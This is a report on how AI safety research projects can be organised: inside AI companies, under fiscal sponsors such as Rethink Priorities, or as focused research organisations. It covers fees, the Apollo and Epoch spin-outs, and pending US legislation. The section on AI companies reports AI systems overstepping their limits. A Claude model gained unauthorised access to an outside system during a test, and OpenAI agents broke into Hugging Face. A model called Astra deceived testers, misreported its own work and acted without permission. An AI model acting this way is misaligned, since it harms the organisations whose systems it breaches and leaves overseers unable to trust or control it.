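The frequency of these changes may matter more to anyone starting a project than any single change. OpenAI had a head of preparedness again by 2026, so the function survived, but a project that needed three years of steady support would have had several bosses in that time. One former employee told Obsolete that even from inside the company, it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised on safety and who was working on it.

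### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Former OpenAI safety staff founded Anthropic, which presents safety as a reason for its existence. It is difficult to tell whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind invests more in its safety groups, because current headcounts are hard to find.

Safety-minded staff at Anthropic work on what its models should be like as well as on what goes wrong with them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Claude, its main AI model (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*), a kind of job that exists only where someone is training a model.

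Anthropic's review of its own security incidents also depended on inside access. In September 2026, the company said it had found a fourth case in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real system during a cybersecurity test. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, according to *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026). No outside group could have searched these transcripts without Anthropic's permission. But the incident happened in January, about eight months before Anthropic disclosed it, so inside access did not produce a quick answer.

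An idea can fail even inside a company with plenty of money, as happened to one researcher at Google DeepMind. Rishub Jain joined its AI safety team in 2023 and studied how people and AI systems could work together to oversee other AI systems. In a 2024 paper, Jain and colleagues found that the combination identified vulnerabilities only modestly better than AI alone. According to NDTV Profit, this discouraged some of the team. Jain thought there was much more to explore, but colleagues disagreed, and Jain left the team. Jain continued the work in personal time, paying for some of the computing power, and left the company in May 2026 to found a nonprofit for it.

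DeepMind's safety researchers may have been right that the results did not justify more effort. But a team that disagrees with one funder can apply to another, an option that an employee does not have. Jain expects to have more resources for this work at the nonprofit than at Google, even though Google spends billions of dollars on AI.

Company researchers may also object to how their employer uses its technology. Alex Turner, another DeepMind safety researcher, resigned in 2026 over Google's agreements with the Pentagon, which Turner said broke the company's ethical commitments. Google replied that keeping users safe was still its top priority.

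### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence that a company's safety staff can affect a product. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had and hadn't done. It also carried out tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

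*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had publicly confirmed its decision to shelve Astra. Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In testing, Astra was less inclined than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that it would take unauthorised actions.

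The cancellation, two months after OpenAI merged safety into research, is good evidence that test results can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that safety staff could overrule the company's commercial interests, because a model that ignores the limits of its task and misreports its own work is also a bad product. OpenAI had another model to sell, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released the day after news of the cancellation. The company was also under unusual pressure. In July its agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September Altman had endorsed a call from Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development. Stronger evidence would be the cancellation of a model that customers would love and that only the safety team wanted to hold back.

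### The resignations of autumn 2026

Several people who were well placed to judge these teams left them within the same few weeks. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August for METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Benton does not single out Anthropic, and attributes its better record on incidents partly to luck.

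Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in early September after four months there, two months before any shares vested. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports Coxon's charge that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. The warning was about where competition would lead. Coxon had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with rivals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

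David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped draft the framework it uses to decide whether a model is too risky to release. In an October essay in *The Atlantic*, summarised in Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening safeguards makes periodic failures inevitable, and that these failures grow more serious as models improve. He said AI developers should run more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection and slower planning. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, as it had just done with Astra.

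The same week, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers from its safety team. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* lists the dismissals among several upheavals in the company's safety division.

Resignations are imperfect evidence, because satisfied employees seldom publish essays about why they stay. But Benton and Robinson held relevant jobs at different companies, and both concluded that AI companies take too little care over safety. Benton blames competition, while Robinson blames an overconfident culture that hurries from one launch to the next. Neither thought a better-run safety team would be enough. Benton wants independent assessments of the companies, and Robinson thinks stronger incentives must come from outside them.

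### Whether to stay

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio asked other safety-minded researchers to leave frontier AI companies too. His *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) argues that the companies' safety efforts do not slow the race enough, partly because they can conflict with the goal of shipping the next model. Bengio has an interest in the matter, since his organisation, LawZero, needs staff and the letter invites readers to join it or similar groups. An earlier essay, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, goes further, arguing that even people who join only to do safety research misunderstand the priorities of companies whose main output is more capable AI.

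Bengio concedes that employees have far more information and resources than the public, which is the main argument for staying. If everyone who worried about safety had left OpenAI in August, someone else would have tested Astra in September, and might have applied a lower standard. Benton describes former colleagues who feel caught by this reasoning, because they expect less conscientious people to replace them if they leave but fear taking part in enormous harm if they stay.

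They also have money at stake. In November, the CBS News article *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* noted that Anthropic's stock market listing had made many of its employees millionaires. The money makes it harder for anyone, including them, to be sure why they stay, though it doesn't make their reasons wrong.

One proposed compromise is for researchers to stay and speak openly. In the LessWrong discussion *safety researchers should take public stance*, one participant supported a global ban or pause on developing superintelligence. Another objected that the proposal assumes both that a ban is the best plan and that the obstacle is the public not knowing how many safety researchers inside the companies want one. Staff can also speak out only as far as their employer tolerates it, and Brundage left OpenAI partly because of such limits.

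The case for staying at an AI company is strongest for people whose work needs an unreleased model or who have a real say in whether a model is released. It is much weaker for researchers who could run their experiments equally well on a model with public weights, because they give up independence mainly for a salary and faster computers.

### Six companies promise internal teams

Leading AI companies have since promised the US government that they will have internal safety teams. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September. On 3 December the White House set dates for putting it into practice. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the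 timetable:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including checks that models do not access systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance |

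The accord gives the internal team a fairly narrow job. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the team must check whether the company's controls and monitoring work, and see that someone fixes any problems. The outside auditor makes a similar check, and both report to the board committee. A company could meet these terms without funding any new safety research. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had safety teams, so the outside auditor and the requirement to report to the board may change more for them than the promise to have a team.

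The commitments are also hard to enforce. The accord is not a law, it sets no standard testing method, and each company hires its own auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The timetable does not include a minimum headcount, a share of computing power or a right for the team to block a release, all of which Superalignment's history suggests a team should ask for.

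Still, a named team that can report to the board is harder to close quietly than one that answers only to a vice president. The new auditors will also need ways to test models, which could create demand for an evaluation like the one our three researchers have designed.

### When to start inside a company

An AI company is a good place for work that depends on unreleased models, needs more computing power than any grant would cover, or is meant to change a particular product. Monitoring agents during training meets all three conditions. A company is a bad place for research that might embarrass it, methods that competitors and regulators need to trust, and ideas that will take years to show results.

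If our researchers joined a developer, they could run their evaluation on models months before release, and the results might change a launch. But the developer could keep the method private, and outsiders would have reason to doubt a test that a company had set for itself. If they did join, they should agree in advance on what they may publish, look for a sponsor with authority over releases, and ask for a written commitment to a set amount of computing each quarter.

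None of this would bind the company for long. Managers can stop a project by refusing computing power or moving its staff, without needing a reason that a funder or court would accept. Staff usually fare better than the project. When the Future of Humanity Institute closed, its staff lost their contracts, whereas OpenAI found other work for the 25 people left on Superalignment and the seven on mission alignment. But GovAI was able to leave Oxford as a team and continue its research under its own name, while employees who leave a company may have to start again without its code, data or models.

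## Fiscal sponsorship since 2017

GovAI left Oxford in 2021 without first having to become a charity, because the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, was its fiscal sponsor for a time.

Colvin (2026), in *Three decades of building fiscal sponsorship using established legal models*, traces fiscal sponsorship to the decades before 1990, when larger American charities helped new projects receive tax-deductible gifts but had no agreed name for the practice. In AI safety, BERI has done administrative work for university groups since 2017 and now also sponsors projects. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that works on animal welfare, AI policy and other causes, opened a larger programme in 2022.

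### From application to exit

A sponsored project usually goes through these steps:

1. The team applies. Rethink Priorities' form takes five to ten minutes. Convergence Analysis holds a call, checks the project's purpose and funding and whether it has room for another team, and answers within two weeks.
2. The team and the sponsor sign an agreement. It sets the fee and settles who approves spending, who owns the results and how either side can leave.
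3. The funder pays the sponsor, which holds the money in a fund restricted to the project. Donors to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, used to give to Rethink Priorities and send an email saying that the gift was for Apollo.
4. The sponsor moves its fee from that fund into its general budget.
5. The sponsor hires the staff. Rethink Priorities does this through its American or British entity, or through an employer of record, a company that employs people on another organisation's behalf in countries where that organisation has no entity.
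6. The sponsor pays the project's bills, keeps its accounts and files the tax returns. Ashgro, a sponsor that specialises in AI safety, has an online portal where project leaders can check how much money they have left.
7. The project closes, moves to another sponsor or becomes independent.

The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9721* (2026), written for the US Congress, explains that donors may lose their tax deduction if the sponsoring charity only passes their money to someone who is not tax-exempt. The charity needs "full control of the donated funds, and discretion as to their use", so it must be free to refuse a payment that the founders want.

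Sponsors tend to play down their authority over projects, though founders who disagree with their sponsor over something serious will usually lose. Rethink Priorities tells applicants that founders keep their autonomy and decision-making authority, and day to day they probably do. But the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which Rethink Priorities sponsors, says it is accountable to Rethink Priorities' board.

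### Two models

*The Models*, a summary of a legal guide by Gregory Colvin and Stephanie Petit, describes six kinds of fiscal sponsorship. Two are common in the United States. Lawyers call them Model A and Model C, but "in-house" and "regranting" are easier to remember.

An in-house project has no legal existence of its own. Its staff are the sponsor's employees, and the sponsor pays its bills and is liable if something goes wrong. The sponsor also owns the project's assets, which can include its code and data. In a guide for small labs, New Media Rights advises them to settle who owns the research, the equipment and the project's name before they sign. Because a lawsuit over one project could damage the sponsor and every other project it hosts, sponsors are careful about hiring, travel and events, and can be slow to approve anything unusual.

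In the regranting model, the project belongs to a separate entity, such as a new company or a nonprofit without tax-exempt status. The entity employs its own staff, signs its own contracts and is liable for its own debts. It normally owns what it produces, although the agreement can give the sponsor a share. The sponsor approves the project in advance, collects donations and grants the money to the entity for stated charitable purposes. The sponsor may insist on only reimbursing expenses the project has already paid.

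Regranting complicates fundraising. Nonprofit Law Blog's *A Deeper Examination Model C Fiscal Sponsorship* advises that the project's entity should not raise money for itself, because that would make the sponsor a mere conduit. Instead, individual team members have to raise money as the sponsor's agents, and the sponsor must remain free to spend it elsewhere if the project breaks the agreement.

The in-house model suits researchers without an employer much better than regranting, because it gives them payroll, contracts and an organisation that can apply for visas on their behalf. Regranting leaves them to arrange all this themselves, and makes more sense for a team that already has a company or is waiting for its own charitable status.

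### What a $600,000 grant pays for

Suppose a funder offers our three researchers $600,000, enough for a year's work at $200,000 each. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) puts the usual sponsorship fee at 10–15% for in-house projects and 4–9% for regranting. Some sponsors of AI safety projects charge less. Ashgro's *FAQs* list a fee of 5–10% of a project's revenue, and Convergence Analysis charges about 7% of what a project spends. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* lists fees that typically start at 14%.

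The fee differs slightly depending on whether the sponsor charges on revenue or on spending. A 7% fee on revenue would take $42,000 of the $600,000 grant. A 7% fee on spending would take about $39,000, leaving $600,000 / 1.07, or about $561,000, for the project.

| Sponsor and rate | Fee | Left for the project | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro, 5% of revenue | $30,000 | $570,000 | 11.4 months |
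| Convergence Analysis, 7% of spending | $39,000 | $561,000 | 11.2 months |
| Ashgro, 10% of revenue | $60,000 | $540,000 | 10.8 months |
| Rethink Priorities, 14%, if charged on revenue | $84,000 | $516,000 | 10.3 months |

The cheapest sponsor may not be the best value, because sponsors offer different services. Rethink Priorities offers to run hiring rounds, apply for visas and organise events, while Convergence Analysis leaves recruitment and management to the team. But a group of three that does not plan to hire would be paying Rethink Priorities for help it may never use.

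The alternative is to set up a charity, which costs less than many founders fear but takes longer. *Form 1023 and Form 1023-EZ FAQs*, by the accounting firm Wegner CPAs, suggests allowing 20 to 50 hours to prepare the full application for tax-exempt status. At $200,000 a year, 50 hours of a researcher's time costs about $5,000. The wait is the bigger problem. In March 2026 the IRS said it decided 80% of full applications within 191 days, and it had not yet assigned a reviewer to any that arrived after 8 September 2025. Most applicants who use a shorter form get an answer within 22 days, but that form is meant for organisations that expect to raise no more than $50,000 a year.

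Luthien, a small AI safety group that set up its own nonprofit, was still waiting for the IRS when it decided to become a company in early 2026. Its reasons included the wait and the slowness of grants.

A new charity also needs someone to run it after the IRS approves it. At an assumed cost of $120,000 a year, including taxes and benefits, a full-time operations manager would use up 20% of the $600,000, which is more than any of the fees in the table. One person is also unlikely to know enough about employment law, accounting, payroll and recruitment to replace a good sponsor, so the charity would probably have to pay outside specialists too.

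Hiring a manager becomes cheaper relative to fiscal sponsorship as a project grows, because the sponsor's fee is a percentage of the project's income. The fee matches the $120,000 cost of a single manager when a project raises about $860,000 a year at a 14% rate, $1.2 million at 10%, or $2.4 million at 5%. Larger projects need more than one administrator, so the actual break-even points are higher, but a project with several million dollars a year can usually afford its own operations team.

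### Rethink Priorities' Special Projects

Rethink Priorities grew from the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff to nearly 50 in four years, and came to see administration as one of its strengths. In July 2022 it launched the Special Projects programme to offer administrative support to others. The programme sponsors outside teams for a fee and incubates some projects that Rethink Priorities starts itself.

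By the end of 2023 it had received 71 expressions of interest and supported 12 projects, according to Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, which reproduces text from the think tank's tax return. The projects' direct costs were $5.1 million in 2023. The projects included Apollo and Epoch, which studies trends in AI, but also the Insect Institute and a professional network for business consultants.

In 2024 the programme supported seven projects, with forecast spending of $6.45 million, according to Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*. A team of four handled the projects' operations for much of that year. From 2022 to the end of 2025, the programme received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects, with $19.7 million in direct costs.

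The programme has supported about one project for every 13 expressions of interest. During 2024 and 2025 it received 124 more expressions of interest, while its count of supported projects rose by only three. Rethink Priorities did not necessarily reject the rest. The form takes a few minutes, and some teams will have failed to raise money or found another sponsor. Existing projects also stayed for years and took up much of the programme staff's time. The low ratio is still a reason for teams that plan to use this sponsor to have a second option.

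Visa sponsorship may be the most valuable service Rethink Priorities lists. By the end of 2025 it had made 32 successful visa applications for the US and UK, for people whose projects could not have sponsored them. It had also added 114 project staff to its payroll. It says it recruited 42 of them directly, but that figure is probably out of date, because it gave the same one two years earlier, when it had run fewer than half as many hiring rounds.

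In the sponsor's own publicity, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, credited the programme with freeing hundreds of hours, and Apollo's chief operating officer, Chris Akin, said it had let Apollo launch far more quickly than it could have alone. These comments are plausible, because both projects went on to hire many people, but they don't show how much worse Epoch or Apollo would have done with a cheaper sponsor or a charity of their own.

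### Epoch and Apollo leave

Epoch AI had funding almost from the start. Epoch's *Our Funding* lists a grant of $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2022, followed by $6.9 million in April 2023 and $4.1 million a year later. Rethink Priorities helped launch Epoch and ran its hiring rounds. Epoch was still a sponsored project in 2024 but has since become a 501(c)(3) charity.

In October 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI another $22.7 million, according to the current list of Epoch's funders. That is more than Rethink Priorities' sponsored projects had spent in total by the end of 2025. A 14% fee on the grant would have been about $3.2 million. A project of that size might negotiate a lower rate, but it would have little reason to stay with a fiscal sponsor.

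Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues started Apollo Research in 2023 under Rethink Priorities' sponsorship. It left to become a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a stated public purpose, and announced the change in January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) expected demand for its research and evaluations to grow faster than a nonprofit could serve. It also wanted to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, and raised seed funding from investors for this.

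The change meant that Apollo had to buy the intellectual property it wanted to keep, because a charity cannot give valuable assets to a private company whose founders and investors stand to profit. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the property and paid the nonprofit the assessed price, which it did not announce. It said the nonprofit's leftover money should go towards the same mission, for example by supporting other work on evaluations.

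Apollo had said publicly in 2023 that it might one day become a company, and it repeated this to the foundations that supported it. To protect its mission after becoming a company, it reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, took the seat.

Luthien avoided the purchase because its founders had assigned their intellectual property directly to the company. Founders who already expect to sell a product have reason to be cautious about letting a charity own it. They could start as a company and use a lower-fee regranting arrangement for any charitable work, although not every funder would accept that.

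### METR grows up inside another charity

METR, the evaluation group that Joe Benton joined in 2026, also began inside a host organisation, but not as a paying client of a sponsorship programme. Its host was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small charity that Paul Christiano ran to work on alignment theory. In 2022 ARC hired Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, and started the team that became METR, then called ARC Evals, to explore how outsiders could test advanced models. Christiano stayed focused on theory, according to METR's announcement, quoted in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*.

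The two groups soon had little reason to share an organisation. METR announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to leave, and on 4 December it took its present name and became a separate nonprofit. It has since tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, according to Wikipedia's *METR* article.

ARC gave METR a place to begin and a leader already respected in alignment research, which a general sponsor could not have provided. But this kind of hosting is hard to apply for. ARC hired someone to build a team it wanted, and strangers with a similar proposal could not have expected the same treatment.

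### Nine months to separate

Eleven weeks passed between METR's announcement and its independence, but the work of leaving can take much longer. The best practical account comes from outside the main AI safety organisations. *What We Learned Spinning Out a Project (From Hive to Sentient Futures)* describes how Sentient Futures, formerly AI for Animals, left Hive, a community for animal advocates. It puts the time from decision to full independence at about nine months and suggests that three to five would often be enough.

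Sentient Futures began as an in-house project of Hive and switched to regranting while it waited for its own charitable status. In the meantime it had to open a bank account and move its files, passwords, mailing lists and project records out of Hive's systems. Getting nonprofit discounts on software took extra time because the IRS can take one or two months to add a new charity to its public register. Some funders were unsure whether Hive and Sentient Futures were still the same organisation.

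The hardest part was deciding to separate. Hive's leaders leaned towards keeping the project until experienced administrators warned them that long-term sponsorship is a heavy burden for a small charity. They advise others to leave sooner, because every shared account makes separation harder. A project that expects to grow can reduce the work of separating by using its own email domain, file storage and website from the start.

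### Sponsors that take AI safety projects

Founders now have a reasonable choice of sponsors. Besides Rethink Priorities, BERI and Ashgro, the March 2026 edition of the *Founder Toolkit* lists these:

- SparkWell, which gives nonprofit projects a temporary home while they test their ideas and prepare to become independent
- Players Philanthropy Fund, a general sponsor with more than 600 projects worldwide
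- Beacon, a new sponsor for researchers working on catastrophic risks
- the AI Alignment Foundation, which makes grants as well as sponsoring independent researchers and educational programmes

Convergence Analysis, another option, wants projects that will spend at least $100,000 a year, can start within six months and have strong prospects of funding. Ashgro is open to smaller and temporary projects, including those run by a single researcher with a grant, and can work with teams in most countries.

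Listed sponsors may still turn projects down. Convergence Analysis accepts only a few and warns that its own limited capacity is often the reason for a refusal. The usual limits on charities' lobbying and election work also apply to the projects they sponsor, though Ashgro can host non-partisan policy research.

Projects that have a legal entity, or have decided to create one, can buy some of the same help without a sponsor. A comment on *Announcing SparkWell* suggests Impact Ops for such projects if they need someone to handle operations.

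### When the host fails

An in-house project depends on its sponsor's survival as well as its goodwill. GovAI's former sponsor, the Centre for Effective Altruism, was part of two charities, one British and one American, that took the name Effective Ventures in 2022. The charities also housed the careers service 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income.

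Effective Ventures had received large donations from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its charitable foundation. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the people handling its bankruptcy could try to recover money it had recently given away. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced a settlement of about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and the foundation in 2022. It also announced that it would wind down after its projects became independent or moved to other organisations.

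Projects at Effective Ventures that had never accepted money from FTX still shared a legal entity with projects that had. Restrictions on how a charity may use a donation offer some protection, but they do not give a project its own bank account, board or lawyer. The projects also could not leave immediately, because Effective Ventures employed their staff and held their contracts and grants.

The Open Collective Foundation, an American charity that hosted more than 600 groups, most of them unconnected with AI, failed for a more ordinary reason. In February 2024 it announced that it would dissolve by the end of the year because its business model was unsustainable. It stopped accepting donations within weeks, and its groups had until the autumn to spend their money or move it to another charity. Groups with paid staff also had to find them a new employer.

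Low fees therefore carry a risk, because a sponsor that charges too little may be unable to pay for the service it has promised, forcing its projects to move at a time they did not choose. Before signing, founders should ask how many months of reserves the sponsor has and who else supports it, and get a written right to transfer their fund, data and name to another charity if it closes. This would not guarantee a smooth exit, but founders would avoid having to negotiate the terms while every other project is also trying to leave.

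### Closer scrutiny in Washington

American sponsors may soon have to disclose much more about their projects. In April 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced plans to collect more information on fiscal sponsorship in charities' annual tax returns (*Treasury Announces Form 990 Transparency Initiative to Expose Hidden Funding*). In July, a House committee voted 23–15 to send the Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act to the full House (Ripon Advance, *Smucker-led Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act heads to full House*, 2026). The bill was still a proposal in October, when Nonprofit Law Blog noted growing scrutiny of sponsors (*Highlights from the 2026 ABA Fall Tax Meeting*, 2026).

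The bill would require a sponsor to name the organisations in each arrangement and report its purpose, dates and annual funding. It would also tax charities that pass money to other bodies without properly controlling it. The Joint Committee on Taxation puts this tax at 20% of the amount transferred, rising to 100% if the charity does not correct the problem. On a $600,000 grant, the initial tax would be $120,000, about three times what Convergence Analysis would earn from hosting the project.

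Supporters of H.R. 9721 want to expose charities that hide where donations go. Adler & Colvin's *H.R. 9721 Fiscal Sponsorship in the Halls of Congress* (2026) reports that nonprofit leaders have asked Congress to withdraw the bill and work with them on a clearer one. Colvin would rather leave the term "fiscal sponsorship" undefined in law, because it covers several arrangements that already have their own legal rules.

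Even if the bill fails, sponsors can expect more paperwork. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026) lists reporting on fiscal sponsorship among the government's priorities for the year to September 2027. A well-run in-house sponsor already controls its projects' money and should be able to comply. Regranting to a new company looks riskier, and sponsors may charge more for it or refuse to do it.

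### A good home for a funded team

Fiscal sponsorship suits a team that has a grant offer and wants to start within weeks. Colvin says projects can sometimes begin within days. Allowing two weeks for a decision and a few more for contracts and payroll is safer, and still much faster than waiting for the IRS. Fiscal sponsorship also suits work that may last only a year or two, since the team can close the project without dissolving a charity.

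Our three researchers would fit this description if they had their $600,000. An in-house sponsor could employ them, receive the grant from a donor-advised fund and apply for any visas they need. As employees of a research nonprofit, they could probably also apply for OpenAI's $1,000 in credits. They would still need to find computing power and persuade a developer to let them test unreleased models.

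A sponsor would do very little for a project without a grant. Rethink Priorities helps projects coordinate and review their grant applications, but it does not write the applications or speak to funders on their behalf. Sponsors do not normally supply a research idea or a missing co-founder. They take on teams that have already solved these problems, which helps explain why projects such as Epoch look so successful.

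The sponsor's board can stop an in-house project, and a funder can stop it by declining to renew the grant. A sponsor has less reason to interfere than an AI company would, because it earns a fee from the project and has no competing product to launch. But the team should settle the exit terms before the first payment arrives, while it can still choose another sponsor.

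## Focused research organisations since 2020

In 2020 the scientists Sam Rodriques and Adam Marblestone proposed the focused research organisation (FRO), a new kind of nonprofit for projects on the scale of twenty engineers working for five years. For a much smaller project, a fiscal sponsor can put three researchers to work within weeks.

The idea came from work on brain mapping. Rodriques and Marblestone worked in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT, where they and their colleagues had trouble finding support for medium-sized teams of scientists and engineers who wanted to build research tools. According to MIT (2025), Rodriques argued for a new structure in the last chapter of a 2019 doctoral thesis. Marblestone then interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields and found the same lack of support.

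### Neither profitable nor publishable

In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) argue that incentives keep universities and companies from producing shared systems and datasets. Universities reward individual credit, which discourages people from spending years on one part of a shared system. Companies reward teamwork, but they need something to sell, and a free dataset earns them nothing. In *Focused Research Organizations*, Wu (2023) describes such products as "neither profitable nor publishable".

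BERI was already addressing this problem in universities by lending engineers to existing groups, but Rodriques and Marblestone wanted a separate organisation for each project. They asked the US government to create 16 of them over four years for about $1 billion, but philanthropists funded the first ones.

The argument is probably weaker in AI than in brain mapping, because AI companies employ many engineers and give some of their tools away. Someone proposing an FRO for AI safety would have to show that no company will build the product, or that outsiders need a version that no company controls.

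### One goal and an end date

A chief executive leads each FRO towards a single goal through a series of technical milestones. Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues set out this design in a 2022 *Nature* article, *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*. The article's two examples of milestones are improving a measurement system's resolution tenfold and collecting a predetermined amount of data.

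By autumn 2025, Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025), in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, were describing teams of 10 to 30 people. The recommended budget and lifespan have varied:

| Description | Budget | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 proposal | $25–75 million | 5–7 years |
| 2022 *Nature* article | $20–100 million | About 5 years |
| 2025 article | $20–50 million | 3–7 years |

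Over five years, a team of 10 with $20 million would cost $400,000 per person per year, and a team of 30 with $50 million would cost about $333,000. Our three researchers budgeted $200,000 each. An FRO costs more per person partly because it may have to buy laboratory equipment and match industry pay for engineers.

Rodriques and Marblestone wanted a fixed end date so that an FRO would not drift from its goal or outlive its purpose. They would renew one only if the extension promised to achieve as much as the original investment. An FRO's founders are supposed to plan from the start whether its product will pass to a lasting foundation, a public body, a company or something in between. Staff know roughly when their jobs at an FRO will end before they accept them, whereas a university centre or a company team can close without warning.

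### How Convergent Research launches an FRO

Marblestone, Anastasia Gamick and Tom Kalil, a former White House technology official, founded the nonprofit Convergent Research in 2021 to launch FROs. Convergent Research's *Get involved* describes the route from idea to organisation:

1. Convergent looks for bottlenecks in a field by holding workshops, commissioning papers and interviewing scientists. It also accepts ideas from anyone.
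2. The founders submit a proposal of a few pages, and Convergent consults experts on it.
3. Convergent finds out whether any donor it knows might pay. It helps to develop the project only if there is enough interest.
4. The founders write a long technical proposal with milestones and a plan for getting the product to its users. Outside experts review it.
5. A donor commits the money and the FRO starts hiring.

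Convergent funds FROs with money from outside donors rather than its own. It looks for an anchor donor who gives at least $10 million and for others who give $1 million or more. The smaller donors can make their gifts conditional on the FRO's progress. Convergent has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 donors since 2021 and launched about a dozen FROs, or roughly $33 million per FRO if nearly all the money went to them.

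Most of the FROs are subsidiaries of Convergent, so a new one has a legal home from the first day. Convergent also provides some human resources services, deals with funders and sits on the FROs' boards, where it can press for a change of strategy or executives. This gives it more say over a project than a fiscal sponsor normally has. The founders still have to recruit the team, and an FRO for AI safety would have to negotiate its own access to unreleased models.

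Convergent has also turned down three or four potential FROs because of their risks to society. This is relevant to AI safety because a tool for understanding models could also help people make them more capable.

### The first ten

Convergent Research's *FRO portfolio* lists ten organisations, half of them in biology or neuroscience. Convergent classes two of the other five as artificial intelligence, and the remaining three work on mathematics, astronomy and the ocean's capacity to absorb carbon.

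The Parallel Squared Technology Institute, which aims to make analysing the proteins in single cells 100 times cheaper, has produced one of the clearest results. Marblestone and colleagues report that it has increased the number of samples researchers can process together more than 27-fold. In a late-2025 interview with the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Marblestone gave the same figure for cost-performance. The two measures differ because processing more samples at once does not cut every cost in proportion, but either would be a large gain.

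Cultivarium, which helps scientists work with unusual microbes, says it has developed growth profiles, molecular tools and DNA delivery methods for over 300 microbes, some of which nobody had engineered in a laboratory before.

These figures come from the FROs and their parent organisation. Marblestone told MIT that no other entity could have released the tools, but testing that claim would require knowing what the same scientists would have done with an ordinary grant. He also thinks people should judge FROs over about ten years, and by that standard it is too early to say whether any of them has succeeded.

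### After the first five years

Cultivarium and the brain-mapping organisation E11 Bio started in 2021, so a five-year term would end in 2026. Cultivarium has found more work. iGrow News' *Cultivarium and Wellcome Partner on $10M Program* reports that Cultivarium will develop tools for studying fungi and archaea, and Watertown Bio reports that a British programme for research contractors has selected it.

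CHI-FRO, which builds computer models of the human mind, moved from Convergent to another nonprofit, the Probabilistic Computing Foundation. Marblestone said in the FAS interview that a few FROs had become new nonprofits and that he expected the first major commercial spin-outs soon.

Some FRO founders have already moved into business. Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo, who founded the brain-ultrasound organisation Forest Neurotech, also co-founded Merge Labs with Sam Altman and others, according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs*. Merge is developing devices to link brains with computers. It raised $252 million (Bloomberg, *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers*, 2026), about five times the largest budget that Convergent now suggests for an FRO. Convergent promises that if a company commercialises an FRO's inventions, academics and nonprofits can still use them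 for research without charge.

None of these FROs has yet reached its goal, handed over its product and closed. But their experience suggests that good teams find other work, which should reassure engineers considering a fixed-term job.

### Lean and AI safety

None of Convergent's ten FROs was founded to work on alignment. The two it lists under artificial intelligence, CHI-FRO and E11 Bio, study minds and brains. According to Convergent Research's *CHI-FRO*, the project's models of the mind should lead to AI prototypes that are "more human-like and better for humans", but the project also has aims in mental health, education and economics.

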